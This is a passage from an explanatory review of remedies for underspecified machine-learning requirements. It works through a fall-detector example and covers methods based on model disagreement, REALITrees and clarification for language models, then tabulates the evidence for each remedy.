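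Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement in those tests. Benoit and colleagues also point out that choosing between models doesn't help if the right one is not among the candidates. Suppose a wearer dozes in a chair, with impact 0 and stillness 0.9. The stillness detector now raises a false alarm, while the impact detector still misses the fall on carpet. A detector with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs 0.45 for the nap and 0.6 for the fall, so it gets both right with a threshold of 0.5, but the team never trained it. The disagreements still show that the team needs recordings of naps and of falls on carpet.

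*REALITrees* (2026) lists every decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best, then uses their disagreements to choose which examples a person should label. This works for decision trees, but nobody can list every good setting of a large neural network. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes a related approach with language models, generating five possible clarifications of each ambiguous or incomplete question and averaging the models' answers over them. This recovered only some of the accuracy lost to underspecification, and the researchers conclude that the system should ask the user for clarification.

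### How the remedies compare

The remedies differ in what they can reveal and in how well researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Unknown gaps it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PerSpecML | Topics on the list that the team had overlooked | Users' ratings, with no comparison group |
| Causal model | Unexpected relations between measured variables | One worked example, with no measured effect on a detector |
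| Built-in rules | None | Controlled experiments, with mixed effects on accuracy |
| REAL | Harmful combinations of conditions in the grammar | One simulated case, with no comparison process |
| Selection by stress test | None beyond the behaviour tested | Controlled evidence that models differ, but not that selection helps in use |
| Training models to disagree | Inputs for which the training data leave the answer open | Controlled comparisons, with results that depend heavily on the set-up |

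The controlled experiments on disagreement mostly used gaps the researchers had created. The researchers knew that the background was the misleading clue and had photographs that separated it from the bird. A team with a real product has neither advantage, so it should expect smaller gains. The evidence for the human methods is weaker, but they can uncover requirements that no recording contains. Two fall detectors might disagree about a fall on carpet, but neither could reveal that the emergency service won't answer automated calls without a contract.
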